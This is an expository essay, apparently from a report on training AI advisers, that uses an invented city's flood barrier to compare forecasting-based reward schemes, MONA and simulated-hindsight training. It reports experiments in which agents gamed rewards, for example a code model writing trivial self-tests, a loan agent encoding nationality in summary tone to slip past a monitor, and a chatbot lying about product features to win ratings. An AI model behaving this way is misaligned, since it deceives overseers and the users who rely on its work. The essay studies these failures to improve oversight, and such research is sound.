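This is the logarithmic score the debater would get on average if the event had probability r. *Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes* (Srinivasan, Karger and Chen, 2023) calls it the cross-entropy scoring rule and notes that a forecaster scores best, on average, by reporting the figure it expects from the person it is scored against. Suppose an adviser believes the gates have a 90% chance of closing but expects the judge to say 99%. It should expect to score −0.127 if it reports its belief and −0.056 if it reports 99%.

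Scoring an adviser by the judge's verdict does no harm when the judge can find out the truth, for example by reading a laboratory's log of a soil sample. But the judge can't look up whether a council will still pay for upkeep in year 25, so an adviser scored on that question learns to predict the judge's opinion of future councils.

The adviser can also change the judge's opinion. Srinivasan and colleagues show that this kind of scoring gives forecasters a reason to push the other person towards certainty. If adviser and judge both say 60%, the adviser scores −0.673. If the adviser says 90% and the judge 95%, the adviser gets a better score, −0.215, even though they no longer agree exactly. A zero-sum debate removes part of this incentive, because making the judge more confident can't raise both sides' rewards at once. But each side still gains by moving the judge's figure towards its own.

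### Indicators that arrive sooner

The advisers could instead forecast things the city can measure within a few years, such as how far the test piles sink in the first year, how much silt collects at the harbour mouth over two winters, and whether the project is over budget in year 3. If they agree on these indicators and dates in advance, the trainer can use the logarithmic score to grade their forecasts against real outcomes, so flattering the judge won't improve an adviser's score.

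Nobody scores the link between the indicator and the goal. Suppose both advisers give the test piles an 80% chance of passing. One thinks the barrier has an 80% chance of working if they pass and 20% if they don't, which makes 68% overall. The other says 40% and 15%, which makes 35%. The barrier is the better choice only above 57%, so the two estimates support different decisions, but both advisers get the same score for their forecast about the piles.

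An indicator can also improve without the plan getting better. If the contractor dredges the harbour mouth shortly before the survey, the silt reading will be low, but it won't be evidence of how the gates will perform in year 20. An adviser rewarded for predicting that reading would learn to predict the dredging.

Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, list "elusive proxies for long-run outcomes" among the difficulties of forecasting extreme risks. They also allow that better forecasting methods might yield only modest information, limited to the next one to five years, though they think even this could save a great many lives. The barrier would still be under construction after five years, and flood losses start to count only in year 9.

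Trainers could avoid the wait by asking a model about old projects whose results are known, but the model's training data may include those results. Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024) warn in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* that such tests are hard to run without clear information about a model's training data, and that some new kinds of question have no suitable past cases.

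### Contradictions between forecasts

Trainers can also check a model's answers against each other. *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr, 2023) gives the example of a model that assigns Argentina a 50% chance of winning the 2026 World Cup. To be consistent, the model must also assign Argentina at least a 50% chance of surviving the group stage. If it assigns less, at least one of the two forecasts is wrong, although the check can't show which.

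Even very strong systems contradict themselves. Fluri and colleagues tested Leela Chess Zero, a chess program that plays far better than any human, on 200,000 artificial positions in which turning or mirroring the board makes no difference to the game. Doing so still changed the program's evaluation, which runs from −1 for a certain loss to 1 for a certain win, by more than 0.05 in 20.2% of the positions and by more than 0.5 in 0.09%. A search designed to find contradictions found up to nine times as many as random sampling.

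In the invented city, the trainer could put three questions to separate copies of the barrier's advocate, as in cross-examination:

- What is the chance that the barrier passes its tests by year 8? 80%.
- If it does, what is the chance that it keeps out every surge for the next thirty years? 75%.
- What is the chance that it does both? 45%.

The third answer should be the product of the first two, which is 60%. A gambler who could bet at the advocate's probabilities would make money whatever happened. The gambler buys a ticket for $45 that pays $100 if the barrier passes on time and keeps out every surge. The gambler also sells two tickets. The first sells for $75 and pays $100 if the barrier passes on time and keeps out every surge, with a refund if it doesn't pass on time. The second sells for $60 and pays $75 if the barrier passes on time. These trades leave the gambler with $90, and the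 tickets then require a net payout of $75 in every case, so the gambler makes $15.

| What happens to the barrier | Gambler collects | Gambler pays out | Profit, counting the $90 |
|---|---|---|---|
| It passes on time and keeps out every surge | $100 | $175 | $15 |
| It passes on time but lets a surge in | $0 | $75 | $15 |
| It doesn't pass on time | $0 | $75 | $15 |

Paleka and colleagues use a guaranteed profit of this kind to measure how inconsistent a forecaster is, though in their version prices move as the gambler trades. The profit can be calculated before any surge happens. They count a contradiction as a failure if it is at least as bad as giving an event a 50% chance and its opposite a 60% chance.

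To find out whether consistent forecasters are also accurate, Paleka and colleagues tested forecasters built on eight language models from 2024 against ten rules of probability, using questions whose outcomes were already known. Breaking the rule in the barrier example was a good sign of inaccuracy. Its correlation with the Brier score was 0.92 on questions from forecasting websites and 0.71 on questions written from news articles. Breaking the rule that the probabilities of an event and its opposite must add up to 100% was a much weaker sign. Its correlation was 0.60 on the website questions and −0.36 on the news questions, where the forecasters that broke it more tended to be more accurate. They tested only a limited selection of models and acknowledge that the connection exists partly because better models are both more consistent and more accurate.

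A measure that picks out good forecasters may still be a bad reward. The team also built a system that adjusts the answers of GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, to remove contradictions. The adjusted answers were more consistent under the rules used for the adjustment, but not reliably more consistent under other rules or more accurate. A model could pass three of the ten rules by answering 50% to everything, though it would fail the barrier check, which would require an answer of 25% (50% of 50%).

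Paleka and colleagues suggest training a second system to look for questions on which the forecaster will contradict itself. A debater could do this, since it already gains from exposing its opponent's errors. But it couldn't use this method to expose an error that is consistent with everything else its opponent says. An advocate that slightly overstates the probability of each of the barrier's ten steps and then multiplies the probabilities correctly passes every consistency check. So does a model that underestimates sea-level rise in all its forecasts.

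The experiments also covered only a few months. For longer horizons, Paleka and colleagues have published 3,000 checks on 900 questions that resolve by 2028. Once those outcomes are known, researchers can test whether consistency in 2024 predicted accuracy several years later.

### Predicting another panel's forecast

Comparing a forecast with somebody else's might reveal a consistent mistake. In *Reciprocal Scoring*, Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021) propose recruiting forecasters with good records and dividing them into two groups that can't communicate. Each forecaster earns more the closer they come to the other group's median forecast. If they all expect the other group to work hard and answer honestly, their best guess about its median is also their best guess about the truth.

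But forecasters can also agree on a lazy answer. Karger and colleagues imagine three people forecasting how many people pandemics will kill in the next century, who win a prize only if they all give the same figure. They could all say zero, or 100 million after a quick search, or 500 million after serious modelling, and in each case nobody would gain by changing their answer alone. But if everybody knows that at least one of the three always does the serious modelling, and expects such modelling to lead to one figure, only that figure is stable.

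Forecasters also have a reason to ignore anything the other group doesn't know. Karger and colleagues would use large groups to prevent this. If each of 50 people has an independent 10% chance of finding an obscure article, the chance that nobody finds it is only 0.5%. This wouldn't work for 50 copies of one AI model, which would miss the same things, so the council would need panels of different models or of people.

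In the first of two studies, Karger and colleagues asked 1,284 online participants in early June 2021 to forecast ten quantities for the end of that month, such as COVID-19 cases and oil prices. They offered one group prizes for accuracy and another prizes for matching a panel of experts, and told a third group that accuracy wouldn't be scored. The median errors, on a scale where lower is better, were −0.53, −0.52 and −0.34 respectively. The group predicting the experts was therefore about as accurate as the group predicting the outcome, although it did slightly worse on a second measure that covered each forecaster's whole range of uncertainty.

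This is encouraging, but the experts were 17 "superforecasters" with outstanding records, and the researchers offered them prizes for predicting the real outcomes. The participants were trying to match the forecasts of a panel that already had a reason to be accurate. The study doesn't show what happens when two groups can only predict each other.

The second study did test that, on a question like the council's. In August 2020, two teams of about a dozen strong forecasters estimated how many Americans would die of COVID-19, first with no change in policy and then under each of 13 policies. The teams never communicated, yet their rankings of the policies by lives saved in 2020 had a correlation of 0.83. Despite this close agreement, both teams were far too optimistic about deaths in both 2020 and 2021. The median forecast without new policies was 280,000 deaths in 2020 and about 110,000 in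 2021. The actual figures were just under 379,000 for 2020 and, by late September, already just under 317,000 for 2021.

Nobody can directly check the estimates of what each policy would have achieved. Later research supports some of the ranking, such as the low rank of a ban on gatherings of more than 50 people. It gives less support to ranking a three-week stay-at-home order first among single policies, though studies define such orders differently. Of the 19 forecasters who completed a survey afterwards, seven said they had sometimes reported something other than their exact belief.

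### Markets that settle on the last forecast

Reciprocal scoring is a form of peer prediction, in which each person's reward depends on other people's answers rather than on the outcome. Srinivasan and colleagues show that rewarding people for agreement doesn't generally make them honest. A forecaster gains by misleading the other person if that person will see the forecast, and otherwise by moving their answer towards what everybody believed at the start.

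Their solution is to score each forecaster against somebody who knows much more. In their "self-resolving prediction market", forecasters arrive one at a time, see all the earlier forecasts and give their own. After each forecast, the market closes with a small fixed probability, for example 4% if the organiser wants about 25 forecasters on average. The final forecast then takes the place of the outcome. The last few forecasters receive a flat fee, and everyone before them earns

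r × ln(q / p) + (1 − r) × ln((1 − q) / (1 − p))

where p is the forecast they found on arrival, q is their own and r is the final one. Suppose an engineer in the invented city raises the barrier's chance of working from 50% to 70%. If the final forecast is 80%, the engineer earns 0.167. If it is 40%, the engineer loses 0.172.

The final forecaster has seen the engineer's forecast and could be misled by it. But several others have added their own evidence in between, and with enough of them the engineer has too little influence to gain by lying. Srinivasan and colleagues prove that honesty is then an equilibrium, meaning that nobody gains by lying if everybody else is honest. Another equilibrium is for everyone to repeat the same number, but then nobody earns anything because nobody improves on the previous forecast.

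The proof assumes that all forecasters start from the same beliefs, reason perfectly, and have evidence that is independent once the true answer is fixed. Engineers who all rely on one laboratory don't meet the last condition, and neither do copies of one model trained on the same data. The method also relies on the judge knowing more than the debaters, but in an ordinary debate the judge knows less. A trainer could try to fix this by getting the final forecast from someone who has read the debate and has independent evidence, such as an insurer's own storm model.

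Srinivasan and colleagues hadn't tested their market on people, and they describe the evidence on related methods as limited and mixed. *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024) calls their design a sequential form of peer prediction and expresses scepticism about settling an ordinary market on its own final price. Such a market would be a bubble, since its tickets would be worth only what the next buyer would pay. The survey also describes a 2019 market on whether scientific findings would replicate, which predicted 75% of the results correctly. The replications took so long that the organisers paid traders according to the final prices. The market's accuracy is not evidence for self-resolving markets, because the traders had expected to be paid according to the real results.

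### A market for each plan

The council could also open one market on flood losses if it builds the barrier and another on flood losses if it raises the dikes, then choose the plan with the lower forecast losses. When it votes, it cancels all trades in the market for the rejected plan and refunds the traders.

The refunds make it cheap to manipulate the decision. A trader who wants the barrier can push up the forecast losses for the dikes, and if the council then rejects the dikes, the trader gets the money back. Srinivasan and colleagues note that such markets therefore require every option to have some chance of being chosen. For example, the council could decide by a lottery that gives the plan that looks worse a 5% chance, and multiply payments in that plan's market by 20 if it is chosen. A false forecast about the dikes would then cost the trader as much on average as if the city always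 raised them. But few councils would let a lottery decide how to protect a city, and traders would still have to wait 38 years for their money.

Even without manipulation, prices can mislead because of the same confounding that distorts other cities' records. Suppose the sea is equally likely to rise fast or slowly, and the council will learn which before it votes. If the sea rises fast, losses will be $600 million with the barrier and $900 million with the dikes. If it rises slowly, losses will be $200 million with the barrier and $300 million with the dikes. The barrier reduces losses by a third either way. But the council has an 80% chance of building it if the sea is rising fast and only a 20% chance if the sea is rising slowly.

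| | Forecast losses if the council chooses it | Average losses if chosen regardless of the sea |
|---|---|---|
| Barrier | $520 million | $400 million |
| Dikes | $420 million | $600 million |

The market forecasts in the first column are correct, but they make the barrier look $100 million worse. Karger and colleagues describe the same problem with face masks. A forecaster might expect more deaths in a year with a mask mandate, even if they believe mandates save lives, because governments are more likely to impose them when many people are dying. Karger and colleagues would instead ask what would happen if the government introduced the policy immediately and everything else stayed the same. They can't check that comparison against any outcome, so they score such forecasts against another panel's.

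A trainer can combine several of these methods because they miss different mistakes. Scores on early indicators penalise an adviser that just tells the judge what the judge wants to hear, and an independent panel may notice an error that passes every consistency check.

| Score against | What it needs | What it catches | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| The judge's probability | A judge who has heard the debate | Errors the judge can check today | Any error the judge shares or can be talked into |
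| Near-term indicators | Measurements and dates agreed in advance | Bad forecasts about the next few years | A wrong link between the indicator and the final result |
| The forecaster's other answers | Several logically related questions | Probabilities that contradict each other | Consistent errors, including consistent optimism |
| Another panel's median | Skilled, independent groups that make an effort | Laziness and individual mistakes | Errors both panels share, and facts only one person knows |
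| The last forecast in a self-resolving market | Many forecasters with independent evidence | Forecasts that later evidence contradicts | Errors common to all the evidence |
| Results in a market for each plan | An eventual outcome, and some chance of choosing every plan | Bad forecasts about the chosen plan | The effect of the plan itself, if the choice depends on the danger |

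## Rewarding a plan for judged foresight instead of results

Suppose the invented city wants more than a forecast and hires an AI agent to run the barrier project by choosing the site, writing the specifications and testing the gates. The agent's developer can reward it for the results of its actions, or use foresight approval, which rewards each action for how useful an overseer expects it to be.

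Flood losses come too late to use in training, so a developer who wants to reward results has to pick earlier ones, such as whether the gates pass their acceptance test in year 8. The agent can exploit this by writing a test in year 1 that covers only calm weather, then installing cheap gates in year 7 that pass it. An inspector who looks at either step alone may find nothing wrong.

*MONA* (Farquhar, Varma et al., 2025) calls this multi-step reward hacking. Reward hacking means earning a high reward in a way the designer wouldn't want if they understood it. It is multi-step when it takes at least two actions, none of which is enough to earn the reward on its own. Flattering the overseer is single-step, because one action earns the reward.

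### Supervising the process

The argument for judging steps in advance predates MONA. Ought, a research organisation that worked on AI for reasoning, made it in *The spectrum* (2022), which calls the approach supervising process instead of outcomes. It gives the example of the James Webb Space Telescope, which engineers expected to work because they understood its parts and its deployment plan, not because they had watched similar telescopes unfold. Ought wants AI to help with multi-decade forecasts and policy, where collecting outcomes is "somewhere between expensive and impossible". It also expects capable systems to game any outcome measure.

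Ought compares two ways to train a business adviser. A developer can train it on returns, so that it learns to choose actions that look good in hindsight, or train it to imitate actions that look good beforehand to a human supervisor, who uses AI tools to help evaluate them. The developer can also combine the two, using a black-box predictor of long-term results to choose between actions that look about equally good in foresight. The city could use such a predictor to pick between two gate designs that its engineers like equally.

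Ought reports no experiments. OpenAI's *Improving mathematical reasoning with process supervision* found that a reward model trained on individual steps was much more reliable than one trained on final answers, but said it is unknown how far this result extends beyond mathematics. The city also could not confirm that supervising the steps had worked, which researchers can do in mathematics.

Ought also concedes that training a whole system on one measure almost always improves performance on that measure. In computer vision and language processing, systems trained this way replaced ones that people had built from separate, understandable parts. A developer who supervises only the process will therefore be under pressure to reward outcomes as well.

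### Short-sighted training with far-sighted approval

Rewarding each step isn't enough to prevent the trick with the acceptance test, because ordinary reinforcement learning adds up the rewards of all the steps. At step i, it trains the agent to choose the action aᵢ that maximises

r(sᵢ, aᵢ) + E[γ r(sᵢ₊₁, aᵢ₊₁) + γ² r(sᵢ₊₂, aᵢ₊₂) + … + γ^(T−i) r(s_T, a_T)]

Here r is the reward, s the situation, T the last step and E the average over possible outcomes. The number γ, at most 1, makes later rewards count for less. An action that earns a poor reward now can still be the best choice if it leads to good rewards later.

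MONA stands for Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval. Farquhar and colleagues, at Google DeepMind, remove all the later rewards from the sum and put an overseer's opinion in their place:

rᴵ(sᵢ, aᵢ) + rᴬ(sᵢ, aᵢ)

The first term is the action's immediate reward. The second is the overseer's approval, an estimate of how much the action improves the prospects for the rest of the plan. The training is short-sighted, but the agent can still learn to plan ahead because the overseer rewards steps that look useful for the future.

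Suppose the agent in the invented city can write a strict acceptance test or an easy one. The overseer gives the strict test 8 points and the easy one 5. In year 8, the agent can expect 3 points for the gates if they face the strict test and 10 if they face the easy one. Under ordinary training with γ at 1, the strict test is worth 11 points in total and the easy one 15, so the agent learns to write the easy test. Under MONA, only the overseer's 8 and 5 points count, so the agent learns to write the strict one. The overseer only needs to see that a strict test is more useful and can do so without suspecting a trick.

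An agent has a "control incentive" on something if it could get more reward by controlling it directly. Farquhar and colleagues prove that when a MONA agent chooses an action, it has a control incentive on the action's immediate result and on the two rewards for that action, but not on any later situation or reward. An ordinary agent has a control incentive on all of them, up to the end of the plan. The proof uses a diagram with arrows from causes to effects. A control incentive exists only if a path of arrows leads from the action, through the thing in question, to a reward that counts for that action, and under MONA no later reward counts.

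This matters when the same people rate the agent for years. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, describe a system that can show conspiracy theories to a man named Bob. He rates the first one −100, but it changes him, and he rates each later one +100. Over more than two steps, the system gets the most reward by converting him. Similarly, an agent in the invented city could spend its first year persuading the council to worry less about floods, so that it would be easier to please afterwards. MONA removes the reward for doing that. But Carroll and colleagues warn that a shorter horizon is an imperfect remedy and can create other incentives to influence people. The theorem is consistent with part of this warning, because a MONA agent can still gain by manipulating the rating of its current step.

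The theorem also doesn't guarantee good behaviour. An agent may carry out the first half of a trick because that half happens to look good, or it may have learned bad habits before this training. A longer horizon doesn't always bring more reward. In one small example from Farquhar and colleagues, an agent earns 91 when it looks one step ahead and −91 when it looks two steps ahead.

### Three tests

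Farquhar and colleagues compared MONA with ordinary reinforcement learning in three environments and gave both methods the same supervision in each. The environments contain tricks that the researchers understood, so they could measure how often each agent used them.

In the first, the language model Gemini 1.5 Flash had to solve programming problems. It wrote ten test cases and then code to pass them. Another model scored the test cases for validity and correctness but ignored whether they covered the whole problem. The reward for the code depended on how many of Gemini's own tests it passed. The researchers told Gemini that it was a "bad programmer", because it was otherwise too good at such problems for training to improve it. They checked its code against separate, high-quality tests.

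After about 500 training steps, the ordinary agent was cheating. Asked to sort a list of numbers, it wrote the same test ten times, using a list that was already in order, and then wrote code that returned the list unchanged. Later, its code returned a constant. The MONA agent sorted the list. It earned a lower measured reward than the ordinary agent, but its code did better on the separate tests.

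The second environment used invented loan applications. The agent summarised each application without mentioning nationality, then accepted or rejected the applicant from the summary alone. A monitor penalised any reference to nationality. The researchers set the "correct" answers to match nationality every time (accept the Welsh, reject the English) but to match the sign of the applicant's cash flow only 70% of the time. Each decision scored +1 if it matched the "correct" answer and −1 if it didn't, so an agent that ignored nationality could average at most 0.4.

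The ordinary agent did better than that, and the monitor almost never caught it. It had learned to describe English applicants more negatively. One applicant was a Welsh teacher with an income of $61,468 and expenses of $61,113. When the researchers changed only her nationality to English, the agent's summary emphasized how little money she had left. Such swaps greatly reduced the ordinary agent's reward but didn't change the MONA agent's. The MONA agent scored about as well as possible without using nationality.

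The third environment was a four-by-four grid with two boxes, a hole and a camera. The agent earned a point for each box it pushed into the hole and lost 0.01 for each move. The episode ended when the camera recorded a box falling in. The researchers wanted the agent to push in one box, but it could block the camera with one box and then push in both. Agents with longer horizons learned to do this, but a fully short-sighted MONA agent didn't. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) examined the released data from a version with a neural network, in which the ordinary agent cheated 91.5% of the time and the MONA agent never did.

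These are good tests of the mechanism because the two methods differ only in how far ahead training optimizes. They are less informative about the barrier because the language tasks had only two steps, the grid task had at most 50, and the researchers knew what good behaviour was in every case.

### When the overseer is wrong, and when the overseer looks at results

Farquhar and colleagues calculated the approval in the grid from how well a perfectly behaved agent would do from each position. When they added random errors to imitate a worse overseer, the short-sighted agent did the task properly less often. Even with large errors, they could find a horizon at which the agent performed well without cheating, though noisier approval required a longer horizon. Agents with no approval also needed a longer horizon to learn the task, but they cheated less than agents with very noisy approval.

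A real overseer would probably be a model that had learned from examples. Heath, an independent researcher, replaced the calculated approval in the grid with simple classifiers trained to recognise good and bad behaviour. The best resulting agent never cheated, but it did the task as intended only 11.9% of the time, compared with 99.9% when the approval was perfect. Most results come from single runs of at most 3,072 training steps, while the original used about a million. Heath points out that an agent that fails at everything has no opportunity to cheat. Longer training might make the agent competent or bring the cheating back.

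Better measurement doesn't solve the separate problem of approval that depends on results. Farquhar and colleagues repeated the loan test, but this time a frozen copy of the model read each summary and made the loan decision, and the agent's approval depended on whether that decision was "correct". The agent quickly learned to convey nationality through the tone of its summaries again, because the tone influenced the frozen model too. Although the training was still short-sighted, approval now depended on the result, which restored the agent's old incentive.

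They list six ways to produce approval, roughly from safest to least safe. The examples from the invented city are additions.

| How the overseer decides | In the invented city | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Predicts whether the step would help if the overseer finished the plan | Engineers ask whether they could build on the step themselves | Rejects steps that only a more capable agent could follow up |
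| Predicts how useful the step is if the agent carries on | Engineers ask whether the step makes a working barrier more likely | Rejects steps whose use the engineers can't see |
| Asks a stronger predictor | The city commissions a research team or opens a prediction market | The predictor may foresee a high score without mentioning that it comes from a trick |
| Finishes the plan in a simulator | Engineers complete the design and run simulated storms | The agent can nudge the engineers into completing a trick |
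| Lets the agent finish the plan in a simulator | The agent completes the design and runs the storms | Nearly the same incentives as ordinary training |
| Waits for the real result | The city adds up its flood losses in year 38 | Is ordinary training |

Farquhar and colleagues expect that the best way to produce approval will often be to predict how useful a step is if the agent carries on, as they did in their main experiments. In a follow-up post, also titled *MONA*, they explain that the future should influence the reward only in ways that a trusted person can imagine and approve of. They avoid using an accurate simulator because rewarding its prediction of the final score would also reward any trick that raises the score.

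### Debate as the source of approval

The overseer still has to judge whether a step is useful, and the step may be too technical for the overseer to assess alone. Irving and colleagues propose holding one debate per action, which could help. Before the agent orders the foundations, two debaters would argue over whether the order makes a working barrier more likely, and the judge's verdict would serve as the approval.

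The judge would have to decide whether a step serves the plan's goal, not just whether it will earn a high reward. Farquhar and colleagues note that in the loan task, traders in a prediction market might notice the hidden nationality and correctly predict a high reward. Debaters could do the same. If the question is "Will these gates pass their acceptance test?", both may agree that they will, with no reason to mention that the test is too easy. If the question is "Does this step make flooding less likely?", the opponent has a reason to point that out.

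MONA needs this kind of help because it doesn't prevent single-step reward hacking, in which the agent learns to take actions that merely look good. Farquhar and colleagues say MONA should work alongside methods that improve the overseer's judgement, and debate is one of these. But a debater also has to look good to win. An optimistic claim that the judge can't check, such as one about upkeep in year 25, may survive the debate and raise the agent's reward, and trained debaters may learn to fool the judge in other ways.

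Farquhar and colleagues suggest that the agent could explain each action before the overseer rates it, but acknowledge that this can make single-step hacking more likely. In *Thoughts on “Process-Based Supervision”*, Steven Byrnes, who works on the safety of brain-like AI, expects such explanations to become more elaborate over time, then manipulative, then outright false where the overseer can't check them. An opponent rewarded for exposing falsehoods is a reasonable precaution, but the three tests of MONA didn't include one.

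A commenter on the post announcing *MONA* replied that overseers are easier to fool about the result of a task that took weeks than about a single step. That seems right for most steps. The commenter also conceded that a sufficiently intelligent agent might confuse the overseer so badly that the ratings would become unrelated to real progress.

### How long a step should be

Whether a trick takes one step or several depends on how the developer divides up the work. If the agent submits the test and the gates together in one 400-page package, the trick with the easy test is a single step and MONA offers no protection. If each order for bolts is a step, the overseer can check the bolts' price and strength but can't tell what they contribute to the barrier.

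Farquhar and colleagues advise developers to use the largest step that they can evaluate accurately, provided it is safely smaller than a step in which the agent could do unacceptable harm. They admit that this may be a severe limit for a very capable agent, and nobody knows how severe.

A developer can also keep the steps short and train the agent to look a few steps ahead. The agent then earns the real rewards for those steps plus the overseer's approval of where they lead. In the grid, looking further ahead usually improved performance but made cheating more likely. When blocking the camera took more boxes, the agent started cheating only when it looked further ahead.

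For the invented city, this could mean using measured results for the first two years, such as how far the test piles sink, and approval for everything after that. The agent would learn from how real soil behaves, which an overseer's opinion can't replace. But, as with any early indicator, the agent could influence the measurements, for example by testing the piles where the clay is stiffest.

One of Byrnes's two objections about step size is that a single step can include a lot of hidden thinking. An agent that thinks privately for five hours and then proposes one email has taken only one step. During those hours it practises planning, and it may acquire goals that reach beyond the email, because predicting what an overseer will approve of involves thinking about the future.

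Byrnes's other objection is that short steps lose the context of the project. Suppose that in year 5 the agent wants to move a hinge by ten centimetres because of a crack that a diver found in year 3. An overseer who reads only the proposal would see a pointless expense. He thinks the agent won't take such actions unless the overseer does almost as much work as redoing the project up to that point. Debate could reduce the overseer's work, because only the debaters would have to read all five years of records. One side can show the judge the diver's report, and the other can say whether it matters.

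### Strategies that no overseer understands

In 2016 the Go program AlphaGo played Move 37 against the champion Lee Sedol. The move looked like a blunder to top players, but after the game they recognised it as brilliant. Farquhar and colleagues say that MONA would make such a move difficult or even impossible to learn, because an overseer would have given it a low rating.

They accept that an agent trained with MONA will almost by definition earn less measured reward than one trained in the ordinary way. But they prove that it can do better than its teacher. If the approval reflects how well an expert would do after each possible action, the agent does at least as well as the expert from every position, because at each step it can pick the best action where the expert might not. If the approval reflects how well a perfect agent would do, MONA finds a perfect strategy. The agent can therefore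 surpass the engineers at choosing between steps they understand.

Byrnes thinks MONA will make AI systems much less useful once they are good at learning from their own mistakes. A MONA agent that sends an email is rewarded for whether sending it looks right to the overseer, not for whether anyone reads it. He thinks even a lazy or selfish employee would be more useful, because the employee has to live with some of the consequences. His argument is plausible, but he offers no measurements, and the three tests can't settle it because simple strategies were enough to do well in all of them.

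Go is also a poor guide to how much the city would lose. Its rules define winning exactly, so a baffling move that wins is a good move, but a baffling step in the barrier project that earns a high score may be brilliant or a trick nobody has recognised. AlphaGo also learned from a huge number of finished games, whereas a coastal city can try its barrier only once. Without an accurate simulator, ordinary training probably couldn't find the barrier's equivalent of Move 37 either.

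Debate might recover some of what MONA loses, because an agent could argue for a strange step and win approval for it. It's unclear whether this would have worked for Move 37, since the players admired it only after seeing the rest of the game. In early 2025, Farquhar and colleagues proposed MONA for much more capable agents, whose tricks people might not detect, and didn't recommend it for the systems of the day.

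### Rating advice after a simulated future

Developers commonly train chatbots on people's ratings of their answers, a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback. If people rate advice before they see its results, the chatbot learns to raise their hopes. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) set out to measure this weakness of ratings given in advance.

Their main test was an invented shop where a customer wanted a product with a certain feature, such as a television with 8K resolution, and only the chatbot could see which products had it. The researchers used a larger language model to play the customers. When the chatbot was trained on ratings given straight after the conversation, it learned to claim that televisions had 8K when they didn't. Satisfaction rose steadily while the real value of the purchases fell below zero.

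To fix this, Liang and colleagues simulate what happens next and ask for the rating afterwards. The model that simulates the outcome doesn't see the conversation, so the chatbot can't influence it with false promises. Suppose the council in the invented city gives 10 points to a barrier that works and 0 to one that fails. An adviser that convinces the council its barrier has a 90% chance of working gets 9 points if the council rates it in advance. If the council rates it after the simulation, and the barrier works in only 60% of runs, the adviser gets 6 points on average, whatever it promised.

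The team then had 200 people shop with chatbots trained in the two ways. The ratings run from 1 to 5. A purchase is worth −1 if it lacks the required feature and at most 1 if it has it. Buying nothing is worth 0.

| Average result | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on ratings after simulated hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Rating straight after the conversation | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
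| Real value of the purchase | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Share who regretted it | 64% | 23% |

The two chatbots got almost the same ratings at first, so a developer who saw only those ratings would have had no reason to prefer the better one. This is a problem for MONA, which relies on ratings given in advance. The customers in Liang and colleagues' experiment were easy to fool because they could not check a claim and had nobody to contradict it. An opponent with access to the product list would have exposed the false claims about 8K at once. The experiment therefore also supports adding debate to foresight approval, at least for facts that someone can look up.

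Farquhar and colleagues answer that hindsight addresses flattery, a single-step problem, but brings back multi-step reward hacking, as happened with the frozen model in their loan test. The two results are compatible because the tests differed in how well the outcome measured a good decision. The shoppers learned whether the television had the feature they wanted, which was the right thing to measure. In the loan test, the "correct" decisions were themselves biased, and the agent learned to exploit this flawed measure.

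In the invented city, simulated hindsight makes most sense for the first vote, when advisers recommend a plan and then have no further influence on it. It makes less sense for an agent that will design the barrier over eight years, because the agent could fit the design to the simulator's weaknesses. If the simulator leaves out silt, choosing gates that silt will jam won't lower the agent's reward.

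Even for the vote, the simulator has to supply the answer to the question in dispute. Whether a television has 8K is a fact about the television, but flood losses over thirty years depend on storms, sea level, upkeep and where people build. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that a simple simulation may not be enough for processes with many stages. If the simulator underestimates sea-level rise, every adviser's reward will be based on a future with too little flooding. The council could have the advisers debate the simulator's assumptions before running it, but the judge would then have to decide how fast the sea will rise.

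## What arguing does to forecasts and strategic plans

A judge who has to estimate how fast the sea will rise needs a debate that makes the estimate more accurate. Several experiments in which people or AI models argued about the future give some idea of whether arguing does this. None of them tested Debate as a training method. Most had no judge, and the participants tried to persuade each other or agree on an answer.

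### The persuasion tournament

From June to October 2022, 169 superforecasters and experts on threats such as pandemics, nuclear war and AI took part in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, participants could earn rewards for accurate forecasts and for written reasons that made other people's forecasts more accurate.

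The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* (2023) reports that the median expert gave a 20% chance of a catastrophe and a 6% chance of human extinction by 2100. A catastrophe meant the death of at least a tenth of humanity within five years. The median superforecaster gave 9% and 1%. The two groups disagreed most about AI and least about nuclear war. Few people changed their minds, even among the most active participants, although they could earn money by persuading others.

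*Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) suggests that people look for evidence that confirms their views when they are unlikely to be proved wrong soon. It notes that the participants most worried about AI made extreme forecasts for the distant future but not for the next few years. This is weak evidence, because someone who sincerely expects the danger to arrive late would make the same forecasts. But those participants also overestimated other people's long-range forecasts of AI risk, which is harder to explain that way.

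Some participants blamed the format. In the comments on the announcement, one said that feedback often took more than a week to arrive, and by then they had forgotten the details. Another wanted calls instead of comment threads.

In a survey of the public run alongside the tournament, people who stated the risk of extinction as odds, such as 1 in 1,000, gave estimates about a million times lower than people who used percentages. A member of the institute's staff wrote that the size of the effect had surprised the team, but thought it probably mattered less for the tournament's participants. It could matter a great deal in a debate judged by an ordinary citizen. If the debaters can choose between "1 in 500" and "0.2%", each will use whichever helps its side, so the rules should set the format in advance.

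### Eleven worried people and eleven sceptics

The institute tried again in April and May 2023 with fewer people and more contact between them. For *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues recruited 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 who were sceptical. The participants spent eight weeks reading, writing and talking on video calls about the chance that AI will cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, defined as human extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters. The worried group were experts whom the project's funder and the effective altruism community had suggested, so they don't represent AI experts in general.

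The median sceptic put in 80 hours and the median worried participant put in 31. The sceptics' median forecast rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, while the worried group's fell from 25% to 20%. This closed about a fifth of the gap, but the arguments explain only part of the change. Of the six worried participants who lowered their forecasts, three said this was because policymakers and the public were paying more attention to AI risk after the release of GPT-4. Each group could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding probably wasn't the main obstacle to agreement.

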